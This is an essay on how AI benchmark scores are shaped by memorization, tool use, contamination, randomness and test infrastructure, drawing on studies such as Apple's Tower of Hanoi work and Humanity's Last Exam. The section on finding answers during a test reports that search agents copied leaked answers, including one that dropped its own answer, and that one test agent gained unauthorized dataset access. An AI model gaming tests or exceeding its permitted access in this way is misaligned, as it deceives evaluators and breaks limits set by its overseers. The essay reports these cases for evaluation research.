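| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four models solved every size with Python, but none solved nine or more disks in any other condition. They could therefore write a correct program whose steps they could not carry out themselves. Five attempts are enough to establish a difference this large.

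Python didn't enable the models to solve every puzzle. None solved Checkers Jumping with three or more checkers of each color under any condition, so they evidently couldn't write a working program for it. On Blocks World, Python raised DeepSeek-R1's score to five out of five at every size, but raised the score of DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without a chain of thought, to only one out of five.

The River Crossing results in the same study are not credible as described. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python succeeded in four out of five attempts at every size up to 13 pairs. They also say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which would make the puzzles with seven or more pairs impossible. Either the boats were larger than stated or the grader accepted invalid solutions.

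### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write a long chain of thought before its answers, and gave it no code interpreter.

Each call to the model asked for a single move. The prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and this method for choosing the next one:

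- If the previous move was not of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model returned a move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. It never had to find a strategy, remember earlier moves or track its progress. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to test a model's ability to carry out instructions separately from its ability to devise a plan.

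The software caught errors in two ways. It discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since the model was often confused when it wrote such replies. It then compared the remaining replies and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every alternative. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong votes go to one alternative, the chance of accepting the right answer with a lead of *k* votes is

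1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If the model made one mistake in every thousand moves, roughly the rate for its shorter replies, it would have practically no chance of completing a million moves without voting. Requiring each move to win by two votes would give it a 35% chance, and requiring a lead of three would give it a 99.9% chance. A lead of three would take at least three calls per move, or more than three million in all, while a five-line program can produce the same list of moves almost instantly.

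The calculation assumes that every move is equally easy and that errors are independent. These assumptions nearly held, but one move took 18 votes. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and in the wrong replies the model treated the first disk listed, number 14, as the top one, so it placed disk 13 on a peg whose top disk was number 2. Voting can't fix a move on which the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one, as Pushkin and Abbé found in Checkers Jumping, so the method may not work as well on other puzzles.

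In preliminary tests, adding disks barely changed the error rate per move. This counts against Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' view that large towers contain harder positions. When the model is given the method and the current position, a move with 20 disks seems about as easy as a move with a few.

### Which claims hold up

The different versions of the task measure different abilities:

| What the model must produce | What success requires |
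|---|---|
| The full list of moves | Knowing a method and carrying it out for hundreds of moves without an error |
| The moves in stages | The same, plus finding its place in the solution at each stage |
| A program | Knowing the method and writing it as code |
| One move per call, with the method supplied | Applying a stated rule once, with software to catch mistakes |

None of them is a good test of finding a solution to a new problem, because the solution to the Tower of Hanoi is widely published.

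Apple's central observation holds up. The models it tested could not reliably write out a few hundred correct moves, and neither the token limit nor ignorance of the algorithm explains this. Its broader claim of a fundamental limit on reasoning does not follow, because a small error rate per move produces much of the same collapse in accuracy. Meyerson and colleagues also showed that a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, can make a million correct moves when software breaks up the work and checks it. The whole system produced that result, so it doesn't show that the model could write the full list in a single answer.

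The critics were right that some of the puzzles were impossible, that the solutions to others didn't fit in the allowed space, and that a model can know the method but fail to list the moves. But they were wrong to treat a correct program as proof that the original failures were only an artifact of the test. A model that writes a program doesn't have to carry out the long sequence of moves itself, which is what the models couldn't do.

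Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must work out integrals by hand. The comparison is fair if the aim is to test whether a model can carry out the steps without tools. But they also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out steps on its own could be expected to write complex code. DeepSeek-R1 did something close to this when it wrote a program for a 13-disk tower after failing to solve a nine-disk tower without code, although the program was simple and familiar. In *The Decoder*'s coverage, Lawrence Chan asks why anyone should judge a language model without its tools when products such as ChatGPT supply them.

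The exact sizes at which these models failed are now mainly of historical interest, but the difficulty persisted in later models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse across nine puzzles in models including Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out after Apple's study. Leading models from 2026 showed the same weakness on Koplow and colleagues' bit-row task.

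## How stored knowledge affects a score

The Tower of Hanoi prompts stated every rule, so a model could not fail the puzzle for lack of a fact. Many question-and-answer benchmarks omit some of the facts a model needs, so their scores also depend on which facts the model has stored.

### Recall, reasoning or both

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish three ways of reaching a correct answer. *Memorization* reproduces text the model has seen, almost word for word. *Comprehension*, in their sense, relies on learned associations. For example, one question asks where Sammy might go if he wants to go where the people are, and a model can choose "populated areas" just because it associates the two phrases. *Reasoning* searches through intermediate steps, for example to find the flaw in an argument about preschool programs.

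Many benchmark items can be answered in more than one way. For example, a model can solve an old competition problem by working it out or by remembering the published solution. A grader that checks only the answer gives the same mark whichever way the model used.

Wrong answers are just as ambiguous. In the closed-book lighthouse test, the imaginary model gets 760 of the 1,000 questions wrong. In 560 cases it lacks only the starting date, in 60 it has the date but miscounts, and in 140 it lacks the date and would miscount even if it had it, but the grader sees only a wrong date in all of them. If the prompt supplied the starting dates, the score would rise from 24% to 80%, which would show that missing facts caused most of the failures.

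### Removing the correct option

One way to separate recall from reasoning is to change a familiar question so that the remembered answer no longer appears. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) did this in *None of the Others* by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. They used 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public test of general knowledge, and 950 from an unpublished Spanish university-entrance exam. Sixteen models answered each question in English and Spanish, without instructions to reason step by step.

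On MMLU in English, the models lost an average of 57% of their original score. This is a relative loss. The average score fell by about 36 percentage points, from 66% to 30%. The table shows some of the individual results:

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 12 | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 24 | 27% |
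| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 26 | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 46 | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 57 | 86% |

The relative losses ranged from 17% to 91% on this test, and from 10% to 93% across both tests and languages. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest losses mostly rely on memorization.

But the replacement makes the questions harder in other ways. In the earlier question about a fallacy, someone who faintly remembers the answer, "appeal to ignorance", can pick it from a list. If it is missing, that person must know enough about equivocation, double negatives and the burden of proof to reject all three. Someone who remembers the term well can still answer the changed question from recall alone, by noticing that the term isn't there.

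Models may also have learned to avoid the option "none of the others", because it is usually wrong in real exams. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% is strong evidence of this, since a model guessing at random among four options would score about 25%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared two uses of "none of the above" as an option on a science test and a mathematics test. The median drop in accuracy was 34.6 points when the phrase replaced the correct option, and so became the right answer, but only 1.2 points when it was an additional wrong option. The presence of the phrase therefore doesn't confuse the models much. The comparison can't rule out a bias against choosing it, though, because such a bias wouldn't lower accuracy when the phrase is wrong.

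The evidence that contamination caused the losses is mixed. Models lost less on the private exam, 50% on average, as expected if they had seen the MMLU questions in training, but the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty. If contamination were the cause, models should also lose less on translated questions, which are probably less familiar than the originals, but the average loss was slightly larger on the translations of both tests.

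These results are from early 2025 or earlier. On MMLU in English, scores fell least for the two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, which suggests that checking each option in writing helps.

### Replacing the facts

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, used a more careful method that keeps the question the same and changes the facts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones.

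Rules kept the invented articles coherent. Events had to stay in the same order, for example, and if an accident caused 14 casualties, the numbers of dead and injured still had to add up to that total. Fifteen people spent about 200 hours checking the material.

The model always has the article in front of it, so it never needs to remember a fact. If it scores higher on the real version, familiarity must be helping in some way. All nine models did score higher on the real articles. These are five of them:

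| Model | Real facts | Invented facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 |

The differences look small partly because the scores are high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 1.8 times as many mistakes on the invented articles.

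The totals also include questions whose answer is the same in both versions and questions that can't be answered from the article. On reasoning questions whose answer changed with the facts, the models lost 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest loss on any one question type was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo model on questions that required an inference other than arithmetic or working with dates.

Very few of the failures on reasoning questions about invented articles come from models skipping the reasoning and giving the answer they remember. Tighidet and colleagues checked how often a wrong answer about an invented article was the correct answer for the real one, and found this in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the failures.

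The loss may not be specific to reasoning either. All nine models also did worse on questions that only required finding a stated fact in the text, and for six the drop was statistically significant. GPT-OSS 20B lost 7.0 points on these questions, the same as on the reasoning questions. Invented names may simply be harder to keep track of.

Accuracy fell as the share of real facts replaced with invented ones rose to about half, but it partly recovered when all the facts were invented. A half-changed article contains false statements about people and places covered in the model's training data, so the text can conflict with what the model learned.

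More reasoning did not remove GPT-OSS 20B's advantage on familiar facts. The model scored 3.1 points higher on the real articles at low reasoning effort, and 4.4 points higher at both medium and high effort.

Replacing the facts gives a much smaller estimate of how far models depend on memory than removing the correct option does. The two methods measure different things, since only one supplies the facts. But the smaller estimate is a more trustworthy measure of familiarity, because replacing the facts keeps the required steps the same and doesn't make models choose an option they may have learned to avoid.

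### Signals inside the model

A more direct approach would be to observe whether a model is recalling or reasoning as it answers. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* mainly looks for internal signs of the difference. Wang and colleagues sorted 24 benchmarks by whether most of their questions need knowledge or reasoning, then examined the internal activity of a few small models.

One of their methods was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier used to predict the correct option from the model's internal activity just before it answers. The probe might find an answer the model recalls, but an answer the model needs to work out in writing may not be there yet.

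The results partly fit this idea. For Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, the probe's best accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks was 29% to 34%, when always naming the most common option would score 24% on one and 28% on the other. The probe did much better on two knowledge benchmarks. For Qwen2.5, the differences were less clear:

| Benchmark | Main demand | Probe's lead over always naming the most common option |
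|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | Knowledge | 69 points |
| BioMixQA (biomedicine) | Knowledge | 22 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | Reasoning | 18 points |
| MathQA (mathematics) | Reasoning | 11 points |

BioMixQA is much closer to LogiQA than to SciQ. The probe may partly reflect the model's accuracy, since a probe can't find an answer the model doesn't have. Qwen2.5 correctly answers about 95% of the SciQ questions but only about 40% of the BioMixQA questions.

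A different signal, the share of a model's internal values that are close to zero, at first seemed to vary in an orderly way across benchmarks. Much of that pattern disappeared when Wang and colleagues added the same ending to every prompt. They found no significant difference between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, with or without the ending.

They also measured how widely the model spread its attention over the text as it wrote an answer. On one knowledge benchmark and both reasoning benchmarks, this spread fluctuated more when the answer was wrong. The fluctuation may therefore help detect errors, but it doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or reasoned incorrectly.

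All these findings are correlations. Wang and colleagues did not change the internal activity to see whether the answers changed, and they make no claims about causes.

A simpler experiment in the same study separates reasoning benchmarks from knowledge benchmarks more clearly. Telling models to write a chain of thought raised the average reasoning score of 14 out of 16 models. It raised the average knowledge score of only 9, and the typical change in that score was close to zero. One would expect this if written reasoning helps a model use facts but can't supply missing ones. The separation is imperfect because some benchmarks classed as reasoning, such as GPQA, also require a lot of specialist knowledge.

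### How search changes a knowledge test

A tool can reduce how much a model needs to store. *T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) considers a model that learns from examples to check whether a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below M. The paper states that any learner with close to the lowest possible error must memorize an amount of information that grows at least in proportion to M³, written Ω(M³). With a tool that checks the sum, the amount falls to zero. The M³ bound can't hold for every learner, because one with the rule for addition built in could check any sum without memorizing examples. The argument applies better to facts that follow no rule, such as the years in which lighthouses were built.

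A search engine can supply those dates, but the model must write a good query, pick out the relevant pages, decide which to believe, and recognize when none has the answer. An open-book score measures these skills together with whatever the model already knew.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows how much prior knowledge can contribute. BrowseComp tests models on facts that are hard to find on the web, yet MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions without any tools when it had four tries at each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With search, they reached about 73% and 70%. Searching added 49 points to DeepSeek's score but only 29 to MiniMax's, so their similar scores with search don't show that they are equally good at finding information.

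The same study tested what happens when a search can't succeed, by removing every document that supported the correct answer from a fixed collection. The remaining documents were irrelevant or only looked useful. Six models averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% when they searched these documents. MiniMax's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. After an unsuccessful search, the models got many questions wrong that they could answer from memory.

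Some of that drop may reflect reasonable caution. A model that finds no support and declines to answer fails the question, although a user might prefer that to an unsupported guess. But the models also often failed to use good evidence. In a separate test with the supporting documents available, the four models examined used the documents they found less than a third of the time.

To reduce the role of memory, *LiveBrowseComp* introduces 335 questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, though people needed similar effort to answer both sets. Newer models will learn the same facts in training, so the questions will need regular replacement.

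### Current scores with and without tools

Anthropic's models now gain fairly little from tools on Humanity's Last Exam. The first three rows below come from Anthropic's September 2026 table, which the software company Vellum reproduces. The last row comes from the web summary *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
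| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |

In 2025, web access raised the score of xAI's Grok 4 on the same test by 13 points, from 25.4% to 38.6%. The smaller gains since then fit the idea that tools add less to a stronger model. Mythos Preview could also run code and had a larger token allowance, so the gains in the table are not from search alone.

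Even a score without tools may reflect more than knowledge and reasoning. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on this exam in an independent run, nearly 5 points below Anthropic's figure. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions because of its safety restrictions. If the refusals were counted as wrong, it got about 58% of the remaining questions right, almost the same as Anthropic's figure.

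Search helps most on questions about obscure facts. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research with and without web search. Search more than doubled the model's score on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and roughly tripled it on Humanity's Last Exam. It made almost no difference on the GPQA science questions.

Scores on short factual questions also depend on how often a model guesses. AA-Omniscience, a newer knowledge test, penalizes wrong answers but not refusals to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs it, gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 40 in June, 7 points above the previous best, and gave Fable 5.1 the same score in September. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions, but it was also more likely to guess when it could have declined. Of the questions it failed to get right, it answered 72.6%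 incorrectly and declined the rest, compared with 63.6% answered incorrectly by Fable 5. The extra guessing would not have lowered its score on a test that counted only correct answers.

### Contamination in training

Contamination can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two degrees of contamination. In *dataset contamination*, the test questions themselves appear in the training data, so the model may remember the answers. In *task contamination*, the model has trained on many similar questions, so it may need less reasoning to answer a new one, just as someone who has solved 10,000 school word problems can do the next one almost automatically.

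Researchers can estimate the effect by testing models on newly written questions of the same kind and difficulty. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an older study that did this for the GSM8K word problems and found that accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions. This method detects memorized answers better than task contamination, because a model trained on thousands of similar problems will also do well on new ones.

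It is less obvious that task contamination should count against a model, since people also get better at mathematics by doing many exercises. The contamination does matter if the score is meant to show how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### Finding the answers during a test

Han and colleagues measured how often three Perplexity search agents retrieved copies of the test they were taking, including its answers, from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents did so for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, 1% on SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the leaked data, and used that instead.

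When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. So few questions were affected that this lowers the score on the whole exam by only about half a point. But blocking one site doesn't remove every leak. Limiting the search to pages from before each benchmark's release also lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, possibly because answers had spread to other sites or because useful new information had appeared.

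Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks anywhere on the web. They ran an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical benchmarks and used another model to detect pages that revealed the answer. The last column below gives the share of questions for which that second model detected such a page, calculated from the paper's counts.

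| Benchmark | Without search | With search | Gain | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 | 24.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 | 3.0% |

The last column gives the upper limit on how much of the gain could come from copying. On MedXpertQA, leaked answers can explain at most about 1 of the 12 points, unless the detector missed a great many leaks. On MedMCQA, an older test that many exam-preparation sites reproduce, leaked answers could in principle explain the whole gain, but they probably don't, because the agent still got about 85% right on the questions without a detected leak.

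The same reasoning casts doubt on Wang, Zhang and colleagues' headline finding that contamination inflated scores on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. That figure matches the difference between the agent's overall score and its score on questions where its search results included no suspicious sites, such as dataset hosts. But the detector found a leaked answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, so copying could have added about 2 points at most. The questions with suspicious search results may simply have been easier.

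A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions tested. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could answer nearly all the questions without those pages.

Developers now guard against such leaks. For Mythos Preview's run with tools, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam, had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had found it on such a site. This rule is slightly too strict, since Mythos Preview might have solved some of those questions without help. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) likewise blocked a list of addresses and used a model to check all 60 runs for leaked answers.

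Blocklists cover only the sources that evaluators know about. Agents may also seek out grading material. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* reports that in 2026 an agent OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to datasets at Hugging Face.

A leaked answer in a transcript doesn't prove that the model relied on it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) therefore tests for reliance by giving agents a correct answer in some runs and a matching incorrect one in others. If the score rises only with the correct answer, the agent is using the answer and not just benefiting from extra text.

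Limiting the search to a trusted collection of documents can prevent many leaks, but only if the benchmark's questions come from other sources. Valyu, a research agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on the MedQA sample. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leak rate was 78%.

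## How randomness in models and test environments affects a score

A model can get different scores on two runs of the same benchmark, even if the questions and tools stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* with 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used, which is as large as many of the score differences between coding scaffolds.

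### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of randomness is sampling, where one early random choice of token can change the rest of the run. For example, an agent that happens to open the right file first may fix a bug that it would otherwise miss.

At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, yet Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. One likely reason is that computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on which other requests the provider's computers are processing at the time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the total can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

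If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A new method that beats an old one by 2 or 3 points on a single run may therefore be no better.

Simulated users, such as the customers in the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, add randomness to an agent's score. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that one model solved 81.6% of that benchmark's retail tasks on a single run, but only 56.1% on all four runs. The agent's inconsistency and the customer's both contribute to this drop. An evaluator could remove the customer's inconsistency by writing its messages in advance, but the customer could then no longer answer the agent's questions.

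The test environment can vary too. A website may change between runs, and the computer running the agent's code may run out of memory.

### At least once or every time

Suppose a model has probability *p* of getting an item right on each try, and the tries are independent. All *k* tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that all of them succeed is

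pass^k = pᵏ

If a model has a 90% chance of solving an item on each independent attempt, it has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@4) and a 65.6% chance of succeeding in all four (pass^4). The same model can therefore look almost perfect or quite unreliable on the same item, depending on which metric is reported.

For a whole benchmark, evaluators average these values over the items. The result depends on how the model's successes are spread, as two imaginary models with the same average show:

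| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on half the items, always wrong on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Even odds on every item | 50% | 93.75% | 6.25% |

More attempts don't help the first model, which probably lacks something that half the items require. The second model can solve every item, but not reliably. Real models can come close to the first pattern on some tasks. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had the same pass@3 and pass^3 on one group of analysis tasks, which means it solved each task on either all three attempts or none.

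A benchmark's average score alone doesn't determine its pass^k, the share of tasks a model solves in all k attempts, because the model's chance of success varies from task to task. If the model in *LOGIGEN* had an 81.6% chance on every retail task, it would solve only 44% of them in all four attempts. It actually solved 56.1%, so its chance of success must be much higher on some tasks than on others.

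*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 58.31% of the time on average. If it had that same chance on every task, it would succeed in all 20 runs on about one task in 50,000, but it did so on 46.89% of tasks, a measure called pass^20. Kimi-K3 was less consistent, solving 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% in all 20 runs. Astra ranked fifth on a single try and second on pass^20.

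### Estimating consistency from a few runs

Evaluators don't know *p*. They run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and estimate pass^k in one of two ways.

The simpler way to estimate pass^k is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, which gives (c/n)ᵏ. This tends to make a model look more consistent than it is. A task solved on 19 of 20 runs still gets 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the credit for pass^20. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses this method and reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, although the model solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) on every run.

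The other way is to count. Out of all the possible groups of *k* runs, it takes the share in which every run succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. *WRIT* (2026) uses this formula with four runs per task and averages the results over all tasks. The estimate is correct on average, but it can be badly off for any one task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but that chance is 16.8% if the agent's true success rate is 80%.

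### Which measure fits which purpose

*SWE Atlas* (2026) uses pass@3 to measure capability and pass^3 to measure reliability. On its coding tasks, models' pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as their pass^3 scores.

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can easily recognize a correct result among several wrong ones. For example, a mathematician with a proof checker can ignore 99 failed proofs if the hundredth is correct. Pass@k also suits some safety tests, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. But it is a poor measure of capability when a model can succeed by guessing. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% with one try and 68% with four.

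Pass^k is more useful when nobody checks the results and each failure does serious harm, as when an agent issues refunds or a safeguard has to block every request for help with a weapon. Pass@1 is enough to estimate how much work gets done when each job gets one attempt. Any report of pass@k or pass^k has to include *k*, because raising *k* increases pass@k and lowers pass^k even when the model stays the same.

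The usual explanation of pass^k can mislead people about a series of different tasks, because pass^k measures how often a model succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a flight-rebooking agent with a 70% success rate, which has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries but only a 34.3% chance of handling three requests in a row. This is correct if every request is equally hard. When difficulty varies, pass^k can differ from the chance of completing *k* different tasks. The first model in the table above has a pass^4 of 50%, but given four different items chosen at random from a large set, it gets all four right only about 6% of the time, the same as the second model.

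### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google published a test of consistency on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family, a model has to answer all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. The models had no search engine or code interpreter.

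The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try but passed only 85.8% of the families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting 97.8% of the prompts right on a single try and passing 92.4% of the families. The weakest model passed 18.6% of the families.

The drop can come from reruns, when a model answers the same prompt differently on another try, or from variants, when it handles one version of a task better than another. A third score, the share of individual prompts the model gets right on all four tries, would separate the two causes. If Astra scored 95% on this measure (an invented figure), reruns would account for 2.8 points of its 5.4-point drop and variants for 2.6.

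The two headline scores are consistent with almost any split of the drop between variants and reruns. If Astra always fails the same 2.2% of prompts, and those prompts are mostly in different families, the whole drop comes from the variants. If it instead fails occasionally on every prompt in the same few families, nearly all of the drop comes from reruns.

Another result also suggests that answers vary between reruns. The top five models all scored 100% on solving each family at least once in four tries. If this means that they solved each of the family's four prompts at least once, every mistake was on a prompt that the same model got right on another try. If one correct answer anywhere in the family is enough, the 100% is much weaker evidence.

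Even the part of the drop that comes from variants wouldn't measure how sensitive a model is to wording, because four prompts give a model more chances to fail than one does, whether or not they are related. A fairer test would compare the real families, each containing four versions of one task, with random groups of four prompts. If the four versions are about equally hard for a model, its mistakes will cluster in certain families, and it will pass more real families than random groups.

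Astra's mistakes seem to be concentrated. If every answer had a 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time, well below its actual 92.4%. Across the models, errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, including misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Only 58% of the prompts include images, according to counts in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

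Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so these scores don't represent easy questions in general. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original prompts, so they would also fail many families if one wrong answer in 16 counted as a failure.

### When the test computer runs out of memory

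A coding agent needs a computer to install software and run programs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes how the limits on that computer changed the scores of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were crashing, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

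The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each task this amount and also used it as a strict maximum, so it stopped any task that went over the limit, even for a moment. The system behind the leaderboard let tasks exceed the limit briefly.

Anthropic then tested six settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all, with the same model, scaffold and tasks:

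| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to as much as about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The score barely changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway.

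Beyond that point, more resources made the tasks easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes would explain less than half of the gain even if every one had become a success. The rest came from agents that could now use memory-intensive approaches. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of standard Python libraries. With a tight limit, the computer runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed under either limit.

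A tight limit therefore favors agents that write efficient code, while a loose one favors agents that make good use of resource-intensive tools. Both are reasonable to test, but a leaderboard that mixes the two settings doesn't compare models fairly. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

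Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the maximum separately, with enough room between them to absorb brief spikes. It also advises being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match. I think this is sensible for coding agents, but the right threshold will differ between benchmarks.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted this method. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. They also gave every task eight hours, which leading models rarely or never exceed. Their version numbers now show whether the models must be run again because the tasks or resources changed, or whether the saved runs only need regrading because the grader changed.

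### Live web or stored pages

Evaluators can't hold the web constant the way they can a computer's memory. An agent that takes BrowseComp in December may find pages that didn't exist in June, and the search company may have changed how it ranks results. If a newer agent scores higher, it may be better at research, or it may just have had access to better pages.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) removes this uncertainty by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents. People checked the documents that support each answer, and the collection also includes misleading documents that look relevant. The benchmark has 830 questions, according to *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026). Because every agent searches the same documents, researchers can change only the search program or only the model and see how each affects the score. *RAVine* (2025) uses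 a similar but larger collection of about 11 million stored web pages.

A fixed collection is less realistic than the web that real users search, where pages fail to load and the answer may not exist. Because its documents have been checked to ensure they support each answer, persistent searching is more likely to succeed than it would be in practice. A fixed collection also becomes a less reliable test over time, as do the questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, because later models may learn its contents in training.

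Training results give some evidence that it matters whether agents use live or stored web pages. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that small agents trained on stored or simulated web pages consistently did worse than those trained on the live web. Different teams built these agents, so the pages may not explain the whole gap. The result also doesn't show that a test on stored pages would rank agents incorrectly.

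A frozen collection of web pages is better for comparing models and for running experiments that others need to repeat. A test on the live web is better for predicting what users will get this month. Researchers who compare two models on the live web should at least alternate between the models' runs, so that any change in the web affects both.

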